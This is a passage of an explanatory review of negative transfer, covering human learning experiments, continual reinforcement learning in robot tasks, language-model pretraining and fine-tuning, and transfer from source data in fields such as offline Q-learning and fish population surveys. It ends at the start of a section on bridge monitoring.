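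Stress makes the extinction problem harder. When Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 97% of them failed the problem, compared with 58% in calmer conditions. Both groups had practised, so some of the difference may be because anxious children do worse at unfamiliar arithmetic. In a 1950 thesis summarised by Shulman, Robert Harris found that stressed people solved the extinction problem more slowly but were no more likely to use the long method on the test problem before it. This suggests that stress makes it harder to abandon a habit without making people quicker to form one.

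Chance tested whether people can learn to resist negative transfer. One group first worked on anagrams and puzzles that required them to abandon an obvious approach, while the other went straight to the water jars. Both groups saw the solution to the extinction problem after attempting it. On the last two test problems, 15 of the 16 trained people used a short method at least once, compared with 7 of the 14 untrained people. Before the extinction problem, 4 of the 16 and 1 of the 14 had done so, a difference that could easily be luck. The training seems to have made people more ready to adopt a better method once they had seen it, but there is little evidence that it helped them find one.

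People can also carry over a general habit of sticking to one method. In a 1964 experiment by Jacobus and Johnson, which Chance describes, one group solved anagrams with the letters always scrambled in the same order, while another solved the same words with the letters in random order. The first group was then more likely to use the long method on the water jars and to fail the extinction problem. Solving anagrams doesn't involve the formula B − A − 2C, so the first group apparently carried over an expectation that one method would keep working.

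### Old words with new partners

Lists of paired words let experimenters control more tightly what changes between tasks. People first learn pairs such as lamp–river, so that they can answer "river" when they see "lamp". They then learn a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as lamp–glove. Psychologists call this the A–B, A–C design. People learn the second list more slowly than controls whose first list had no words in common with it. One explanation is that the old partner comes to mind and competes with the new one.

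These controls differ from target-only learners because learning any list gives people practice at learning lists. Suppose people need 12 rounds to learn a list with no preparation, 8 rounds after an unrelated list and 10 after a conflicting one. The conflict adds two rounds, but people who learned the conflicting list still need two fewer than target-only learners, so by that comparison the transfer is positive. An unrelated first list is the right control for isolating the effect of the changed partners, but it can't show whether people would have been better off learning nothing beforehand.

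Psychologists concluded from such work that, as a general rule, interference is greatest when similar stimuli require different responses. The water-jar experiment fits this rule, because the extinction problem looks just like the practice problems but needs a different method. The rule also holds in the linear networks that Hiratani analysed, both for learning the new task and for remembering the old one. In people too, learning the pair lamp–glove may make it harder to remember the earlier pair lamp–river.

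### Learning one rule, then another

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in the same people. Participants learned a rule (task A), learned task B, and then took another test on task A. The two tasks were similar for some people and dissimilar for others. They also trained neural networks on the same kind of sequence. How well a learner picks up task B shows transfer from A to B, and the final test shows how much learning B has damaged the memory of A.

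When the tasks were similar, learning task A helped both people and networks more as they learned task B. But they also showed more interference when they returned to task A.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose task A is to multiply a number by 10 and task B is to multiply it by 11. Given the number 6, a learner who starts task B with the old rule answers 60, which is close to the correct answer, 66. If the learner then adjusts the old rule instead of storing a second one, the learner will wrongly answer 66 on returning to task A. If task B were to multiply by 50 instead, the old rule would help little, and the learner would have more reason to keep the two rules separate.

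The networks behaved much like the first learner in this example. They learned task B faster by reusing their solution to the similar task A, but this altered the solution so that it no longer worked as well for A. Researchers can establish this in a network by inspecting its internal representations, but in people they have to infer it from behaviour.

The helpful effect of similarity need not contradict the rule from word lists, because the two kinds of experiment vary different things. In the word lists, the stimuli stay the same and the correct answers change completely, so the old answer "river" is no closer to the new answer "glove" than any other wrong word would be. When two numerical rules are similar, the old answer can be nearly right.

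Holton and colleagues call people who showed interference after learning two similar tasks "lumpers", and those who avoided it "splitters". Lumpers were better at learning what the stimuli had in common and at generalising to new settings, while splitters were better at remembering what was unique to each stimulus. A lumper would probably start better on a related task, and a splitter would be more likely to retain the first one.

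Holton and colleagues reproduced the two patterns by changing how they trained the networks. In "rich" training, a network changes its internal features substantially and develops a compact representation built around shared structure. In "lazy" training, the features change little and the network keeps more distinctions between inputs. Rich networks behaved like lumpers and lazy networks like splitters. This shows that a difference in representation is enough to produce both patterns in a network. The result is weaker evidence about people, because nobody assigned participants to be lumpers or splitters, and the two groups may also have differed in memory, effort or strategy.

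The comparison between similar and dissimilar tasks also doesn't show whether learning task A first harmed any group, as measured by the negative transfer gap. People with dissimilar tasks benefited less from task A, but they may still have learned task B faster than people who had never seen task A. Testing this would require a group that learned only task B. The drop in performance on the final test of task A is a real loss, but it reflects forgetting rather than negative transfer.

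### One task at a time, or both together

The effect of similarity also depends on the training schedule. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) taught people a spatial task and a conceptual task with either similar or different underlying structures. Some people learned the tasks in separate blocks, and others switched between them throughout training.

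When training was interleaved, people did worse on tasks with similar structures than on tasks with different ones, but when training was blocked, similarity improved performance and helped people transfer what they had learned. This agrees with the results of Holton and colleagues, whose participants also learned one task before starting the next. The training schedule may matter because blocks let people settle on one structure before they use it elsewhere, whereas frequent switching makes similar structures easier to mix up.

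However, blocked training helped only when the conceptual task came first. A single similarity score can't explain this, because it is the same whichever task comes first. The pooling thresholds in the previous section have the same limitation, since the distance between two sets of coefficients doesn't depend on order either. Researchers who teach the tasks in only one order could therefore find a benefit that disappears in the other order, or miss one that appears there.

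Menghi and colleagues obtained similar results with a neural network model. Their experiment on people, like the rule-learning experiment, compared similar tasks with different ones, so the worse performance under interleaving does not show that people would have done better learning one task alone. Interleaving also makes it unclear which task is the source and which the target.

### From the laboratory to ordinary learning

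Random assignment makes laboratory experiments good evidence about causes. Crooks and McNeil's groups differed only in how much they had practised, so the practice probably caused the failures. Such experiments are much weaker evidence of how often earlier learning harms people outside the laboratory, because the experimenter decides how often the old method fails.

The same practice that causes trouble on an extinction problem saves time on ordinary ones. People given one practice problem took an average of 32 seconds to solve it, while people given forty took 18 seconds on their last. But the failure rate on the extinction problem was 11% after one practice problem and 57% after forty. If a failure wastes five minutes, the extra 39 practice problems save time on later problems as long as fewer than about 1 in 11 requires a different method. These are rough figures from small groups, and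 they leave out the time spent practising, but they show how much the benefit of practice depends on the mix of problems a person meets afterwards.

The length of the experiment also matters, because negative transfer can be temporary. A driver who changes from a manual to an automatic car may reach for the missing clutch pedal, but the habit usually fades with practice. Educational psychologists tend to regard negative transfer as a problem mainly in the early stages of learning. A water-jar session ends after a few test problems, so it can show whether people start badly, but not whether they end up worse at the task. To find that out, researchers would need to let both groups practise the target task until they stopped improving.

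## Experiments on neural networks

With neural networks, experimenters can get a learner trained only on the target task by training a second network from random weights. Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many experimenters use comparisons that need less. Some compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Others compare two models that had different amounts of pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. A score below either baseline is a real loss, but it doesn't show that the network would have done better without the source.

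Early experiments often had to create harmful source data. Wang and colleagues corrupted images and labels because the image collections in standard benchmarks were usually too similar to show the harm clearly. With a corruption rate of 0.7 and labels on 30% of the target images, the Amazon photographs lowered DANN's accuracy on SLR images from 79.5% to 70.4%. The corruption also let the researchers check where the harm came from. When they removed the corrupted photographs, accuracy rose to 81.6%, slightly above the target-only level. Most later experiments use ordinary tasks without deliberate corruption.

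### Robot tasks learned one after another

The most dramatic harm from undamaged tasks occurred in a simulated robot arm that learned push-wall almost perfectly from scratch but failed at it after learning sweep-into. Ahn and colleagues trained the network for 3 million steps on each task. They froze no weights and didn't penalise changes during the second task, so training on push-wall could overwrite everything the network had learned about sweeping.

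To see how common this was, they chose 24 tasks that a fresh network learns almost perfectly within 3 million steps and sorted them into eight groups by name. For each of 39 ordered pairs of groups, they trained a network on a random task from the first group and then on one from the second. They repeated this ten times per pair with each of two algorithms, SAC and PPO. The baseline was the same algorithm trained on the second task from scratch.

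With SAC, the order of the tasks mattered, as it did in the experiments on people. Learning a Push task first did little harm to the next task, but SAC often learned Push tasks less well when they came second. Sweep tasks harmed later tasks and were harmed by earlier ones, while Plate tasks rarely showed either effect.

The experiment is much better at detecting harm than benefit because networks trained from scratch already succeed nearly every time on the chosen tasks. A source task that only made learning faster would leave the final success rate unchanged.

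### Why restoring plasticity was not enough

Ahn and colleagues tried four remedies for loss of plasticity on the three-task sequence. ReDo resets units that have stopped responding to inputs. InFeR penalises a network when its features lose variety. CReLU replaces the activation function to stop the training signal from collapsing. Wasserstein regularisation keeps the distribution of weights close to that of a newly initialised network. All four keep the network able to change, but none is designed to remove a specific behaviour the network learned from sweep-into.

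Another experiment gives more direct evidence that old knowledge can impair new learning. Ahn and colleagues used SAC with Progress & Compress, an older method that stores past knowledge in one network and learns each new task in another. Connections called an adaptor pass features from the first network to the second. They tested the method with and without the adaptor, and with and without resetting the learning network before each task. Only the version with a reset and no adaptor learned push-wall properly. A freshly reset network learned poorly when it received features from the old task, even though its own weights had no earlier training that could have reduced their plasticity.

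The adaptor might also have made the network harder to train for reasons unrelated to its content. Attaching it to a store of random features would test this.

### Reset & Distill

The method that Ahn and colleagues propose, Reset & Distill, separates learning a task from remembering it. It uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward that will follow. For each task, it takes these steps:

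1. Train an actor and a critic from random weights on the new task.
2. Run the trained actor and record the situations it meets and the probabilities it gives to each action.
3. Train a second actor to reproduce those probabilities, along with a small stored sample from every earlier task.
4. Add a small sample from the new task to the store, then reset the first actor and the critic.

The second actor learns only by imitation and never interacts with the new task. Its training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and the recorded ones.

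The table compares the method with alternatives on longer sequences. It gives the average negative transfer gap in percentage points of success, with SAC first and PPO second, over ten repeats. The researchers chose the easy and hard sequences for having very little and very much negative transfer, and the random sequence contains eight randomly chosen tasks. ClonEx is a method that protects old tasks by penalising changes in the network's actions on stored examples. (The PPO version omits a part of ClonEx designed only for SAC.)

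| Method | Easy | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.6 / 37.9 | 50.0 / 62.4 | 19.3 / 42.5 |
| ClonEx | 5.7 / 42.5 | 51.3 / 60.8 | 27.6 / 43.8 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | 19.6 / 32.5 | 55.8 / 61.0 | 21.3 / 27.5 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | 11.7 / 7.5 | 50.3 / 46.2 | 23.2 / 28.6 |
| Reset & Distill | 0.2 / −2.5 | 4.1 / −2.5 | 1.4 / −1.3 |

Loss of plasticity probably explains part of the harm. With PPO on the easy sequence, InFeR reduced ClonEx's gap from 42.5 to 7.5 points. On the hard sequence, InFeR removed only about a quarter of the gap with PPO and almost none with SAC. ClonEx showed almost no forgetting on the hard sequence, but its gap was as large as plain fine-tuning's, so protecting old tasks did not help with new ones.

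Reset & Distill avoids harm by transferring nothing while it learns. Its gap should therefore be close to zero, apart from whatever the second actor loses by imitation, and the table shows that this loss is small. However, the method has to train from scratch on each task, even when an earlier task would have helped. Its success also doesn't show whether negative transfer or loss of plasticity caused the harm, because a reset removes both.

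### Later work on robot sequences

*Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer didn't solve the problem either.

PPO looks less bad in *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on a standard benchmark of tasks learned in sequence. Its average performance was weak, but its results for forward transfer and forgetting were competitive. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ahn and colleagues, since an algorithm can transfer as well as other algorithms and still do worse than if it had started from scratch.

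Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the benefits of earlier learning that are lost when a network is reset for every new task. When a task arrives, their method briefly tests three starting points: the network from the previous task, a second network that combines what earlier networks learned, and a network with random weights. It then trains from whichever earns the most reward. If the combined network does best, the new learner either copies its weights or imitates its actions early in training. They report better results than earlier methods on image-based and continuous control tasks.

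This test is limited because it measures only early performance. A network can initially earn more reward than a random one and still learn more slowly or reach a lower final level. On a task like push-wall, all three starting points might fail at first, so their early rewards would barely differ. The method should work best when early reward predicts later learning, but negative transfer can disrupt that relationship.

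### Language models that became harder to fine-tune

For a language model, pre-training on general text is the source task and fine-tuning is the target task. More pre-training usually makes a model better at predicting text, and engineers have often assumed that it also makes the model a better starting point for fine-tuning.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took versions saved at different points in one pre-training run and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the Anthropic-HH dataset. The learning rate sets the size of the updates, and for each version they chose the rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task. The reported scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

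Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it then performed about as well as a version trained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion.

The baseline here is a model with less pre-training. The experiment is relevant to when to stop pre-training, but it is not evidence that a model with random weights would have done better.

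The harm also depended on the target task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same versions to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving the score on that task. But it increased the damage to other abilities, and the longest-trained versions ended up scoring lower than earlier ones on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

Engineers usually lower the learning rate as pre-training goes on, so the saved versions differed in their final learning rate as well as in how much text they had seen. To remove this difference, the researchers pre-trained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Models with more pre-training were still harder to fine-tune in several settings.

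#### The proposed mechanism

Springer and colleagues call the mechanism progressive sensitivity. The longer a model has trained, the more a weight change of a given size damages what it has learned. When they added random noise to the weights of their small models, the same amount of noise raised error on general text more after longer pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised this error more in models that had been pre-trained for longer. At first, pre-training improves a model faster than it makes the model fragile. Past some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and that point comes earlier when the changes to the weights are larger.

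They prove a version of this for a linear network with two layers, which learns the features of its source task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Suppose the network has d inputs and someone adds noise with standard deviation γ to every weight. Learning one more feature of strength s then changes the noisy network's expected squared error by

2dγ²s − s².

The first term is the extra error that noise causes once the network relies on the feature, and the second is the ordinary benefit of learning the feature. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.8, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Late pre-training mostly adds weak features, so it eventually makes the noisy network worse.

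Here the updates are strong enough but cause damage, whereas in the LoRA analysis by Nwemadji and colleagues, strong pre-training leaves too weak a signal to learn from.

The theory and many of the small-model experiments measure error on general text, which is the source, so they mostly show forgetting rather than negative transfer. With a tuned learning rate, very long pre-training worsened performance on the fine-tuning task for two of six datasets, the classification tasks TREC and RTE, and raised error on general text for four of the six. The fall on AlpacaEval is therefore better evidence of negative transfer than most of the controlled experiments. A lower learning rate can limit the damage to old abilities, but the model then often learns less about the target.

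It is unclear how far the result extends to larger models. The harm appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such harm in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the harm depends on this ratio, it would appear in a 7-billion-parameter model only after about 17 trillion tokens. Nobody has shown that the threshold scales this way, so the 7-billion-parameter results are only weak evidence that larger models avoid the problem.

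### Fine-tuning models below one billion parameters

Developers often train very small models on a large amount of text for their size so that the models can run well on phones. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 135 to 500 million parameters and two larger ones on 10,000 mathematics problems from the OrcaMath dataset. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the baseline is each model before fine-tuning.

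| Model | OrcaMath: before | All weights | LoRA | GSM8K: before | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.5 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 39.3 |
| OLMo-1B | 7.0 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.5 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 18.5 |

Nair and Tao conclude that full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, harms models below about 500 million parameters. The strongest evidence comes from the 360-million-parameter model, which got worse with full fine-tuning and better with LoRA on all four tests. The evidence from the smallest model is weak, because it could barely do the problems before fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning slightly improved its score on one test, MATH. They report a single score for each condition, with no measure of variation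 between runs.

They also describe a "total collapse" of the Qwen model on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, where full fine-tuning lowered its score from 2.33% to zero. The scores for three of the five models fit a test of 300 problems, and in such a test this would be a fall from seven correct answers to none. LoRA lowered the score too, to 1%. SVAMP problems are generally simpler than those in GSM8K, where the same model got 36% right before any fine-tuning, so the low starting score may reflect the format of its answers more than its arithmetic. (The SVAMP scores of the 360-million-parameter model and Gemma do not fit a 300-problem test, which makes comparisons between models less secure.)

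Nair and Tao's explanation is also open to doubt. They argue that full fine-tuning pushes a small model's weights away from values that encode useful knowledge. But the smallest model also failed to learn the new data well with full fine-tuning, as its loss levelled off at about 0.82, compared with 0.74 for LoRA. They used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for LoRA and give results for only one rate per method, so a better choice of rate might have removed some of the difference.

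The drops in accuracy on OrcaMath are also closer to failed training than to negative transfer, because the model was training on the same kind of problem it then got wrong. A drop on GSM8K or SVAMP after training on OrcaMath fits the term better. None of these results suggests that the models would have done better without pre-training, since a network with random weights could hardly learn to solve word problems from 10,000 examples.

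### When to introduce specialist data

Fine-tuning has to change a model more when little of its pre-training data resembled the target data. Engineers can reduce this problem by mixing some of the target data into pre-training, then fine-tuning on it as usual.

Researchers tried this in 2026 with models of the same design as OLMo-1B, pre-trained on 200 billion tokens. They used three specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. Each dataset supplied between 0.1% and 5% of the pre-training tokens for its models. At 5%, a model went through its specialist dataset about 33 times before fine-tuning. The baseline model was pre-trained for just as long on general text alone, then fine-tuned on the specialist data.

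Early mixing lowered the final error on unseen specialist text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but for music the mixed model matched the baseline's best result with 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens. It also lost less of its general ability during fine-tuning, probably because it had less left to learn. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit of early mixing grew from about 2% to 5% as the researchers removed Japanese text from the rest of the pre-training data.

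The same approach can backfire when the specialist dataset is small. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the advantage shrank as pre-training passed 120 billion tokens, and in some cases the mixed model did worse than the baseline because it had seen the same few pieces so often that it began to memorise them. For the 30-million-token dataset, adding the music only in the last tenth of pre-training worked better. A large share of specialist data causes a similar problem. When music made up 10% of the mixture, the model did better at first, but its error on unseen music began to rise after roughly 50 billion tokens.

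The target data are the same in both conditions, so this experiment measures the effect of timing. It shows that some of the difficulty of fine-tuning comes from leaving all the target data until the end, but it does not show that general text harmed the model.

### Mixtures of code and synthetic puzzles

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) varied the source data more systematically. Ordinary Python code made up 70% of every mixed model's pre-training data. The other 30% came from three sources in varying amounts: OpenCodeInstruct, which pairs programming instructions with solutions; a set of 12 synthetic tasks, such as tracing short programs and planning routes; and 15 simpler synthetic tests from earlier research. All the models then had the same short fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct.

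The target was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each model made 20 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. The baseline model was pre-trained only on ordinary Python and received the same fine-tuning. The table shows the results for mixtures of OpenCodeInstruct and the 12 synthetic tasks. The numbers of problems are calculated from the percentages.

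| What filled the last 30% of pre-training | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| More ordinary Python (baseline) | 16.5% | 27 |
| Synthetic tasks only | 15.9% | 26 |
| 75% synthetic tasks, 25% OpenCodeInstruct | 18.9% | 31 |
| Half of each | 20.7% | 34 |
| 25% synthetic tasks, 75% OpenCodeInstruct | 22.6% | 37 |
| OpenCodeInstruct only | 19.5% | 32 |

Replacing a quarter of OpenCodeInstruct with synthetic tasks seemed to help, though the gain was a modest five problems out of 164. The synthetic tasks seemed not to help on their own, but the drop of one problem is no evidence of harm. Rubin estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test problems, which leaves out the variation from retraining each model. Each score is also the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates it by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

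Because the total amount of pre-training was fixed, every synthetic example replaced other training data. A mixture could therefore score below the baseline because the synthetic tasks taught the model something misleading, or only because they displaced useful Python.

Rubin's clearest case of harm came from letting an algorithm set the mixture. ADO is a scheduler that gives more training time to whichever data it predicts will reduce the model's error fastest. In all three runs where it could shift training freely among sources, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to less than 5% of the adjustable data within 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps. The resulting models scored 16.5%, 9.1% and 15.2%, compared with 18.9%, 20.1% and 20.1% for the fixed mixtures they started from. The worst solved 15 problems, 12 fewer than the baseline with no synthetic data.

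The scheduler followed a signal that had little to do with the target. Error fell detectably faster with more practice on 10 of the 12 synthetic tasks, but a model trained with those tasks filling the adjustable share of its data did no better at programming. So fast progress on a source is poor evidence that the source will help. The three scheduled runs also ended with almost the same share of OpenCodeInstruct, but their scores differed by more than 7 points. Their other ingredients differed, but a spread this wide is another reason not to read much into small differences in the table.

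### From language to time series

Some of the strongest evidence for helpful transfer comes from a pair of tasks that look unrelated. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements taken over time. They divided the possible values into 1,024 ranges and treated each range as a word, so that forecasting meant predicting the next word. Their baseline was a target-only learner, the same network started from random weights.

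The language-trained network learned faster and reached a lower error than the random one. When both networks could change all their weights, the random network needed 6.8 times as many training steps to match the language-trained one. The factor was still 5.2 when the researchers restricted the language-trained network to LoRA corrections in its attention layers. It fell to 2.3 when they froze all of the language-trained network except its input and output layers, while the random network could still change all its weights.

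To find out why, Roger and colleagues looked at gradients. The gradient for a training example is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the error on that example, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If two examples have opposite gradients, an update that reduces the error on one increases it on the other. They measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients of 32 time series. This average is 1 when all the gradients point the same way.

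In the language-trained network, the gradients agreed well from the first step, and the error began to fall at once. In the random network, their similarity stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error did not start to fall until then. Language pre-training apparently gave the network features that led many different time series to produce similar changes in it. The researchers suggest that text and measurements share patterns such as repetition, trends and sudden shifts.

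They found traces of these patterns before any training on time series. They fed ordinary text to the frozen language model and fitted a single linear formula that turned its internal states into curves. The curves matched 686 different real time series, compared with 54 for a network with random weights. They also had some value as forecasts. When the researchers matched the first half of a real series to the most similar curve and used the rest of that curve as the prediction, the average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last observed value. But the curves were more accurate in only 37% of cases, so their lower average error came from a minority of cases in which they did much better.

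The study used one model, one collection of time series and, according to its listed settings, one random seed. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of learned features from the effect of the starting weights' basic statistics, such as their size. Shuffling the language model's weights within each layer would be a useful control, because it would keep their sizes but destroy the learned features.

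The robot experiments used the same kind of baseline but had the opposite result. One likely reason is that a language model has learned from an enormous range of text, while the robot's network had practised a single movement. Another is that a robot collects its own data. If it keeps making sweeping movements, it may rarely reach the situations it needs to learn push-wall, much like the bandit learner that stopped trying the best arm. A forecasting network receives the same time series however bad its predictions are, so its early mistakes do not limit the data it can learn from. Neither study tested these explanations.

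Other researchers disagree about how much language pre-training helps with forecasting. Roger and colleagues cite several studies that found little benefit and attributed good results to the network's design or to the way it divides values into ranges. Studies that found large benefits mostly had little target data or tested the model on unfamiliar kinds of series. In Wang and colleagues' photograph experiment, the source was also more useful when target data was scarce.

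## Studies on real data: how often sources harm and whether checks catch it

People often have several sources of mixed quality and too few target records to tell which will help. They can use every source or try to select the good ones. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) compared both approaches with a learner that used only target data, first in a simulation and then on records of people's choices.

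### Using all the sources or only some

Q-learning estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation and then acting as well as possible. The learner uses these estimates, called Q-values, to choose its actions. In offline Q-learning, the learner has only a fixed set of past records, so it cannot correct a mistake by trying actions itself.

Guo's simulated benchmark has one target task, five source tasks and four possible actions. In the target, the fourth action is usually about 0.2 worse than the others and makes up 3% of the records. Two sources closely resemble the target and one differs moderately. In the other two, which Guo designed to mislead, the fourth action is usually 0.7 to 1 better than the rest.

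Guo ran the benchmark 30 times at each of five sample sizes. Harm counted as "material" if the average true Q-value of the chosen actions fell more than 0.01 below the target-only learner's. Wrongly choosing the fourth action in about 5% of situations would lower the average by that much. The table's last two columns compare the selective method's averages with the target-only learner's.

| Records per task | Runs harmed, all sources | Runs harmed, selected sources | Change in Q-value error | Change in value of chosen actions |
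|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 3 | −17.8% | +0.019 |
| 50 | 20 | 8 | −21.4% | −0.009 |
| 80 | 21 | 8 | −20.2% | −0.020 |
| 120 | 17 | 2 | −12.4% | −0.002 |
| 170 | 8 | 0 | −17.2% | +0.002 |

Using every source caused material harm in 84 of the 150 runs, compared with 21 for the selective method. These rates depend on Guo's decision to make two of the five sources misleading, so they are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in practice.

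The selective method did well at 30 records partly because it used no source in 10 of the 30 runs, which made harm impossible in those runs. It did material harm in 3 of the other 20. At 170 records it did no material harm, but it slightly lowered the value of the chosen actions in 5 of the 30 runs.

Using every source caused harm less often at the largest sample sizes, probably because Guo's model gives each task its own Q-values and assumes only that they are correlated, so enough target records can outweigh the sources. Simple pooling, by contrast, becomes riskier as both samples grow.

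### Better estimates, worse decisions

The selective method estimated Q-values more accurately than the target-only learner at all five sample sizes, but chose worse actions on average at three of them. This can happen because the choice depends on which action has the highest estimate, while the average error counts all four actions equally.

Suppose two actions have true values of 0.10 and 0. A target-only learner estimates them at 0.30 and 0.10, an average squared error of 0.025, and picks the better action. A learner that also uses source data estimates them at 0.04 and 0.06, which lowers the average squared error to 0.0036 but leads it to pick the worse action.

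Guo's learner also subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate before comparing actions, to discourage choices based on little evidence. With 30 records, this penalty cut the selective method's use of the fourth action from 49% of situations to 23%. Source records shrink the penalty by making the learner more certain, and the smaller penalty may have made the fourth action look safer than it was.

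### Why the selection check missed the harm

Guo's method tests each source by how well it helps to predict target records that the learner has not seen. It hides a third of the target records at a time, predicts them with and without the source, and computes

L = Σ log( p(y | target and source) / p(y | target alone) ),

where the sum runs over the hidden outcomes y. A positive L means that the source improved the predictions. To be selected, a source needs an L of at least 1.03 nats, and more if its mix of situations and actions differs from the target's. A further check compares the selected sources together with the target alone, and the method discards them all if they make the predictions worse.

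All 21 materially harmed runs must have passed that final check, because a run that fails it becomes a target-only run. At 80 records per task, the average score on the check was 0.94 out of 1, yet the method materially harmed 8 of the 30 runs.

The misleading sources explain only a minority of these failures. The method selected one or both of them in 6 of the 150 runs, so at least 15 of the 21 harmed runs used only the better sources. The moderately different source may have caused some of those failures, since the method often selected it and it overrates the fourth action by 0.08.

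I think the check's main weakness is that it has almost no evidence about the fourth action, which is the most likely to cause harm. Only two or three of the 80 target records involve it. A source can pass easily by improving predictions for the other three actions, even if it leads the learner to overestimate the fourth. The check also has to score predictions against estimated Q-values, because the records contain immediate rewards but not each action's true long-term value.

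### Learning from other people's choices

Guo's second study used real records from 156 people who repeatedly chose between two cards as the chances of reward slowly changed. Each person was a target in turn, with seven others as possible sources. Guo trained the learner on the first 30 choices in each block of 50 and tested it on the last ten.

When the learner considered only immediate rewards, its average payoff per choice was 0.003 with the person's own records and 0.012 with selected sources, a difference of about one extra good outcome in every 110 choices. The same number of randomly picked sources gave 0.009, so about 60% of the gain came from using other people's records and the rest from choosing them well. The results were similar in two settings that also counted future rewards.

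These gains are averages over all 156 people, so some people could have had losses. Guo added the comparison with random sources after examining the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

### Counting fish

Biologists often monitor fish by recording how many they catch per hour. The catch depends on how many fish there are and how easy they are to catch, which varies with conditions such as streamflow. Capture–recapture surveys, in which biologists mark the fish they catch and see how many marked fish turn up again, can separate the two but are expensive. *Accounting for variable detection functions in temporal abundance modeling via transfer learning* (Collins, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) used such a survey to learn how conditions affect catchability, then applied the result to ordinary catch records from other places.

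The method assumes that conditions affect catchability the same way in both places. In a simulation where this was true, the method's 95% intervals for the population trend contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that used only the catch records and assumed constant catchability.

Collins and colleagues then ran more simulations that violated the assumption. One condition had an effect of −2 on catchability in the source but −1 or −3 in the target.

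| Effect in the target | Typical error in number of fish: catch records only | With transfer | Trend interval contains truth: catch records only | With transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 651 | 591 | 49% | 43% |
| −3 | 1,597 | 634 | 7% | 35% |

(To put the two models on the same scale, they used the source's average catchability to convert the simpler model's results into numbers of fish. The baseline is therefore fully target-only for the trend but not for the number of fish.)

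The only sign of harm is the fall from 49% to 43%. The main simulations used 100 runs per scenario, and with that many runs a difference this size could easily be chance.

Transfer should begin to do harm when the condition's effect in the target is less than about half its effect in the source, so I think Collins and colleagues are too generous when they suggest that transfer may help as long as the two effects have the same sign. Ignoring the condition leaves an error equal to its effect in the target, while the transferred correction leaves an error equal to the difference between the two effects. With effects of −2 in the source and −1 in the target, both errors have a size of 1, which probably explains why transfer made so little difference. If the target's effect were −0.5, the error would be 0.5 without the correction and 1.5 with it.

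They also applied the method to smallmouth bass in 19 sections of Pennsylvania rivers. In one section of the Susquehanna, the correction made a decline after a disease outbreak look less severe. Nobody knows the true number of fish, so the result cannot show whether the correction helped.

Held-out catch records also could not show whether the transfer was sound, because they contain no separate information about catchability. The decision to transfer has to rest on judgement about the rivers and survey methods, as with the checks that need no data. One reason to doubt the transfer is that biologists did the capture–recapture survey by day and collected the other catch records at night.

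### Detecting damage in bridges

In *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on three laboratory bridges with supports in different places. They imitated damage by adding small weights and trained a classifier to recognise each bridge's condition from its vibration frequencies.

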